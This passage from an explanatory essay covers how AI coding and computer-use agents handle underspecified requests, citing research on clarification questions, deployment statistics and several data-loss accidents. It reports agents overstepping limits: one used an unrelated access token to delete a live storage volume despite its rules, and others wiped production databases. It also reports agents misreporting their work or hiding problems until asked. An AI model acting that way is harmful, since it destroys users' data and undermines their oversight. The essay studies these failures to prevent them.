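| Expected behavior | What the program should do instead | 33% or 65% | 0.105 |
| External references | What a linked document says | 15% | 0.065 |

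In the paper by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the table lists error information as missing from 65% of reports, but the text gives that figure for expected behavior. The discrepancy affects their conclusion that the information people omit most often isn't what agents need most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most needed. The conclusion would then rest mainly on version and environment details, which people rarely left out but which had a fairly high weight.

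The weights come from Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide the credit for a joint result. A contributor's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings across every order in which the contributors could join. For example, suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither error information nor implementation details, 36% with only the error information, 24% with only the details, and 44% with both. Error information adds 16 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 18. The details add 4 points if they come first and 8 if they come second, so theirs is 6. The two values add up to the total improvement of 24 points.

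Vijayvargiya and colleagues created 700 cases by removing one to three of six types of information from bug reports. An agent fixed the bug in 23.7% of these cases, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict the agent's success from which types were present, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each type contributed to the predictions. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking of the six types by contribution is uncertain.

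A question about something important is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. Answerable questions tended to involve something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command, while unanswerable ones were about things like the order in which internal components run. The full report is only a rough guide to what its author knows, because they may have left out facts they could easily have supplied, or pasted an error message they didn't understand.

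The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, with a reward that averages four scores:

1. the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer
2. the share that are specific to this bug and don't repeat one another
3. the share that are answerable
4. the average weight of the information that the questions ask for.

A set of questions that does badly on one score gets no credit for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could do well on the third score by asking about things the report had already stated. Rewarding the model for fixed bugs would have been more direct, but the researchers would have had to run a coding agent for every set of questions.

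| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 bugs in the test, so the important result is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. For one bug, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 Nano asked only redundant ones, while CLARITI asked nothing.

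When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless information. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable and still helped the agent fix 29.6% of bugs. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable.

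### Comparing asking with carrying on

An agent that asks a question and then succeeds might have succeeded anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the difference during training. Their method works as follows:

1. It stops a practice conversation at some point and chooses a question from a prepared menu.
2. It runs the agent from that point several times with the question, and several times without it. In the runs without it, the agent can still ask questions of its own.
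3. It subtracts the average score without the question from the average score with it. The result is called the residual query value.
4. It trains a small separate model, the controller, to predict this value, and uses the same scores to train the agent.
5. It repeats the process with the improved agent, because the value of a question changes as the agent learns.

A question about backups is very useful to an agent that would otherwise delete the files without checking, but it may be useless once the agent has learned to read the backup program's settings. When updates to the controller stopped during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

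Other training methods reward a question for reducing uncertainty about what the user wants, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does. But an answer can reduce that uncertainty without helping the agent decide what to do. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers won't help, but asking when he has to arrive might. When a version of CLEAT used a measure of uncertainty to choose which questions to try in training, the agent did worse on two of six tests than when nothing guided the choice.

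The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three of the ten tests. The second column is the most relevant here because it shows how often the agent correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete and needed a question.

| Method | Travel planning | Judging when to ask | Answering incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.7% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Value of information, with a tuned threshold | 49.2% | 71.9% | 44.6% |
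| Reward for reducing uncertainty | 43.8% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| Reward for success at the task | 42.3% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
| Imitating good examples | 50.5% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average on all ten tests, although some of its leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. Correctly judging that information was missing didn't guarantee that the agent would obtain all of it. On the test in the last column, the agent did so in only 35% of tasks.

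This approach replaces guessed probabilities with measured results, but someone still has to score them. If a test counts every failed task equally, the agent will learn that deleting the only copy of a record is no worse than choosing the wrong file format. The method also has to repeat the same point in the task many times with the same hidden goal, which is possible with a simulated user but hardly with a real one.

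### Questions that add little

Agents waste many of the questions they ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers for simulated users with different backgrounds. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. About 9% of the answers conflicted with the task. The agents' average score was 0.14 in runs with a conflicting answer and 0.29 in the others.

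Even useful questions bring diminishing returns. In Pu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions of a user described as very busy, which raised its progress score by 16.7 points, or about 0.13 per question. With a user described as waiting to help, it asked 142 more questions and gained only another 8.9 points, or about 0.06 per question. Whether the extra questions were worth asking depends on how else the user could have spent the time.

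Restricting an agent's questions can remove useful ones along with useless ones. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that set up engineering design problems. When one agent was allowed to ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions on tasks whose instructions were complete. The researchers then limited it to questions about items it had labeled as assumptions. It stopped asking questions on the complete tasks but got three fewer results right, because it failed to ask about some of the items it had labeled.

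### Stating an assumption and carrying on

Instead of asking, the agent could tell the administrator, "I'm assuming these files are backed up, and will delete them in an hour unless you object." He doesn't have to reply if the assumption is right. OpenAI's guidance, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, recommends this for trivial points. Under this guidance, models should attempt most requests and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

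In the log example, suppose that reading the statement costs the administrator 0.2, and that he knows whether copies exist. The value of stating the assumption depends on how likely he is to read it and object in time if it is wrong:

| Chance that he stops a mistake in time | Lost records cost 20 | Lost records cost 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| 0% | 8.3 | −0.7 |

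Asking is worth 8.5 in both columns. When the loss is 20, stating the assumption is better if the user would stop at least one mistake in five. When the loss is 200, the user would have to stop at least 92% of mistakes, so the agent should wait for an answer unless it is almost certain that the user is reading its messages.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. In one test on ambiguous factual questions, where the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer clarifications in total, even counting the corrections.

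REVOIR also did well when the user couldn't correct it afterwards. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Ordinary agents asked for less clarification when they reasoned more. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve an answer based on the interpretation of the request they had already chosen.

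A long task may involve too many assumptions for anyone to read. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that records its assumptions in a ledger before it derives anything. Each later step lists the assumptions it relies on, so a researcher who rejects one can see which results depend on it. A similar ledger for the log files would show that the deletion relies on the assumption about backups but the disk-usage report doesn't.

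*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that used agents to verify an operating system, in which nobody could review all the agents' assumptions. The researchers periodically had an agent write a status report, then started a fresh agent and asked it to explain the project and its plan. This often exposed an assumption that had been holding up the work. Sometimes an agent had already found a serious problem but didn't mention it until someone asked.

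### When to ask

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They set these points as a share of the number of steps that the agent usually needed with complete instructions. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts at these rates:

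| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% |
| At 50% | 44% | 36% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns its goal late has probably spent its time on the wrong job. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which file to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task, but in this table most of its benefit is gone by 30%. They also write that answers after the halfway point are worse than none, but their results include an exception. On a set of programming tasks with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 68% of the time when the information arrived 90% of the way through and 56% when it never arrived. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

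When the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are now about a year old.

If the agent doubts that the administrator wants the log files deleted, it should ask at the start. But it should look at the disk before asking about backups, since it might find the answer itself. Waiting does no harm, because the agent can measure disk usage and list old files whether or not backups exist. The last good moment to ask is just before the deletion, which might come 10% or 90% of the way through the task, so the share of steps completed is a poor guide to when a question becomes too late.

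Some questions arise only once the agent is working. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people using web-browsing agents, notes that many assumptions arise at points nobody could have predicted during planning. Participants liked being asked questions during the task, but the researchers expect that asking about every decision would overburden them. Interruptions may also confuse the agent, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' freelancing tasks.

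When people can't put their preferences into words, it works well for the agent to show them a draft, such as a list of files to delete, and then ask about it. If the administrator rejects the list, the agent has wasted some work, but no records are lost. But he would probably approve a list of 4,000 file names without reading it, so the agent should group the files by the program that wrote them and put any without a backup at the top.

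## What happens when deployed agents guess or ask

In ordinary use, agents get incomplete requests from real people and can do real damage. Companies that sell agents can count how often their agents stop to ask questions and how often users step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such counts for about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent.

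Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but less often than it stopped to ask. Claude sorted the reasons for both kinds of stop, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
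| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify the request itself, though offering a choice of approaches can also reveal an unstated preference. In almost a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, some of which the agent might have obtained earlier by asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so asking more often on hard tasks doesn't prove that it asks well.

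Claude Code asked much less often in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

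Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their agent stopped so much less often than Anthropic's study suggested, and they don't explain the difference. Baumann's users are early adopters working on public projects, and the data come from later in 2026. Anthropic may also have counted more kinds of stop as requests for clarification. In any case, it isn't safe to conclude that agents in general ask more often than users interrupt them.

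### What users correct

A user who pushes back may be complaining about a bug, which no clarification question would have prevented. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what had gone wrong. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions where a developer objected to something the agent had done. An episode could belong to more than one category:

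| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Leading cause within the category |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a stated constraint | 38% | It didn't follow a clear instruction (74%) |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% | The instruction was underspecified (44%) |
| It misreported its own work | 23% | Unclear from the record (48%) |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% | Unclear from the record (50%) |
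| It misdiagnosed the project | 12% | It acted before gathering enough information (41%) |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% | It expanded the scope of the task (67%) |

The second row contains guesses about the request. In one episode, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. The fifth row contains guesses about the environment, such as blaming a stale cache for a build failure caused by one particular file.

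Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of all episodes to underspecified instructions and 11% to acting too soon. Asking or looking first might therefore have prevented up to about a quarter of the breakdowns. The share could be higher, because they couldn't determine a cause for another 27%. These figures are rough, since two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample, and the language model matched their final answer in 72%.

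In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. However, the agent rarely corrected itself. About 9% of episodes had a recorded resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The low rate of lasting damage may therefore depend on developers watching the agent.

More capable agents seem to need fewer corrections. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions and used a simulated user to raise the original user's points whenever a new agent's work called for them. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. A hint that something might be wrong counted as a fifth of a correction. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic saw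 Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks double, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Wu and colleagues kept only sessions with clear goals and checkable outcomes, about 1% of the recordings. This probably underrepresents vague requests, so real users may have to correct agents more often than in this sample.

### Three accidents

In a few cases, an agent has destroyed data by acting on a belief about its environment that it hadn't checked. The accounts below come mainly from the people who lost the data, sometimes through news reports.

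In 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. A command to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist may instead rename the file to the folder's name, so each file can overwrite the one before. This destroyed all but one of Gupta's files, and attempts to recover them reportedly failed. Listing the new folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake. Asking Gupta would not have helped, because he didn't know whether the command had worked either.

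In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he was working on a new laptop and wanted the site to share some infrastructure with his existing course platform to save money. He managed both with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on the laptop caused the automation to misidentify which infrastructure was real and which was safe to delete, so it deleted the live course platform instead of cleaning up duplicates.

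The platform's database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboards. The automatic snapshots disappeared too, as Grigorev wrote in a post that deepakness reproduces in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. He eventually recovered the database, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his blog alexeyondata. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, and the live database would have been on that list. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he would very likely have recognized it.

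The third accident happened in July 2026. Antipov (2026) describes it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, allowing it to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of the database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which the tool erases and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the address of the live database.

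The tool reset all 22 tables, which contained the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The agent noticed, stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. He could restore most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site. It isn't clear whether the agent thought the live database was disposable or didn't know that the command would erase it. It could have caught the first mistake by comparing the database's address with the live site's settings, and the second by reading the command's documentation. The developer could also have told the agent at the start that the database was live.

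### When the agent already had a rule

In another well-known accident, an agent also acted on an unchecked belief, despite instructions that should have prevented it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential problem while working in staging, a test version of the system. To fix it, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds. The volume held the company's live data and its recent backups. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

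According to the agent, its rules prohibited guessing, and also prohibited running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the second rule didn't literally cover storage volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot and adds that the data were eventually recovered.

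Cases like this differ from the other three because the agent already has the information it needs to stop. Better ways to find unstated assumptions won't help much if an agent ignores what people have told it. The two problems also had different leading causes in Tang and colleagues' data.

The unstated assumption in the PocketOS accident was Crane's. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. If the agent had asked him what the token could do, he would probably have given the wrong answer. He would have done better with a simpler question, such as whether the agent was allowed to delete a volume at all.

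### Asking for approval

Most coding agents have features that give users a chance to catch such mistakes. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, that agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started. Users can turn on automatic approval to skip these requests, or use a planning mode in which the agent discusses the work before doing it. Cursor's version, Plan Mode, is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced this limit. Some harnesses, such as Codex, also give the model a tool for asking the user questions.

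Nobody appears to have measured how often users read approval requests before accepting them. Many users turn the requests off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

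Watching an agent works best when mistakes develop slowly, since nobody can be expected to interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds. Approval requests come early enough to prevent such mistakes, but they help only if the user considers them carefully. *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a discussion started by dsr12 (2026), quotes Grigorev admitting that he let Claude Code produce and carry out a Terraform plan instead of reviewing it himself.

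Even a user who reads an approval request may not see the problem, because the request usually shows a command without the assumption behind it. The developer who lost his 22 tables might well have approved a command whose name suggested a harmless comparison. A request that said "This will erase the database at the following address, which I believe is disposable" would have been much harder to approve by mistake. But an agent can write such a request only if it knows what the command does.

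### What the records leave out

Anthropic chooses which figures to publish about its own product, and it relied on Claude to classify the sessions because privacy rules prevented its staff from reading them. The public collections don't have this problem, but they overrepresent developers who are willing to make their work public. They also overlap, because Tang and colleagues' data include an earlier release of SWE-chat, and 48 of the SWE-Together tasks also come from SWE-chat.

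Reported accidents don't show how often agents destroy data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such damage, but the bigger problem is that nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. A single later Anthropic study sampled about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, so accidents would be extremely rare if 188 were the true total. But most people who lose a folder probably don't report it.

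Published accidents also tend to be sudden and obvious. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The loss of an old log file, however, could go unnoticed for months, and by then people may not connect it to the agent.

Good guesses are even harder to count. When an agent correctly assumes that "old" means 90 days, the user gets the right result and has no reason to mention it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users didn't push back after roughly half of their prompts. Some were satisfied, and others hadn't yet noticed what the agent had assumed.
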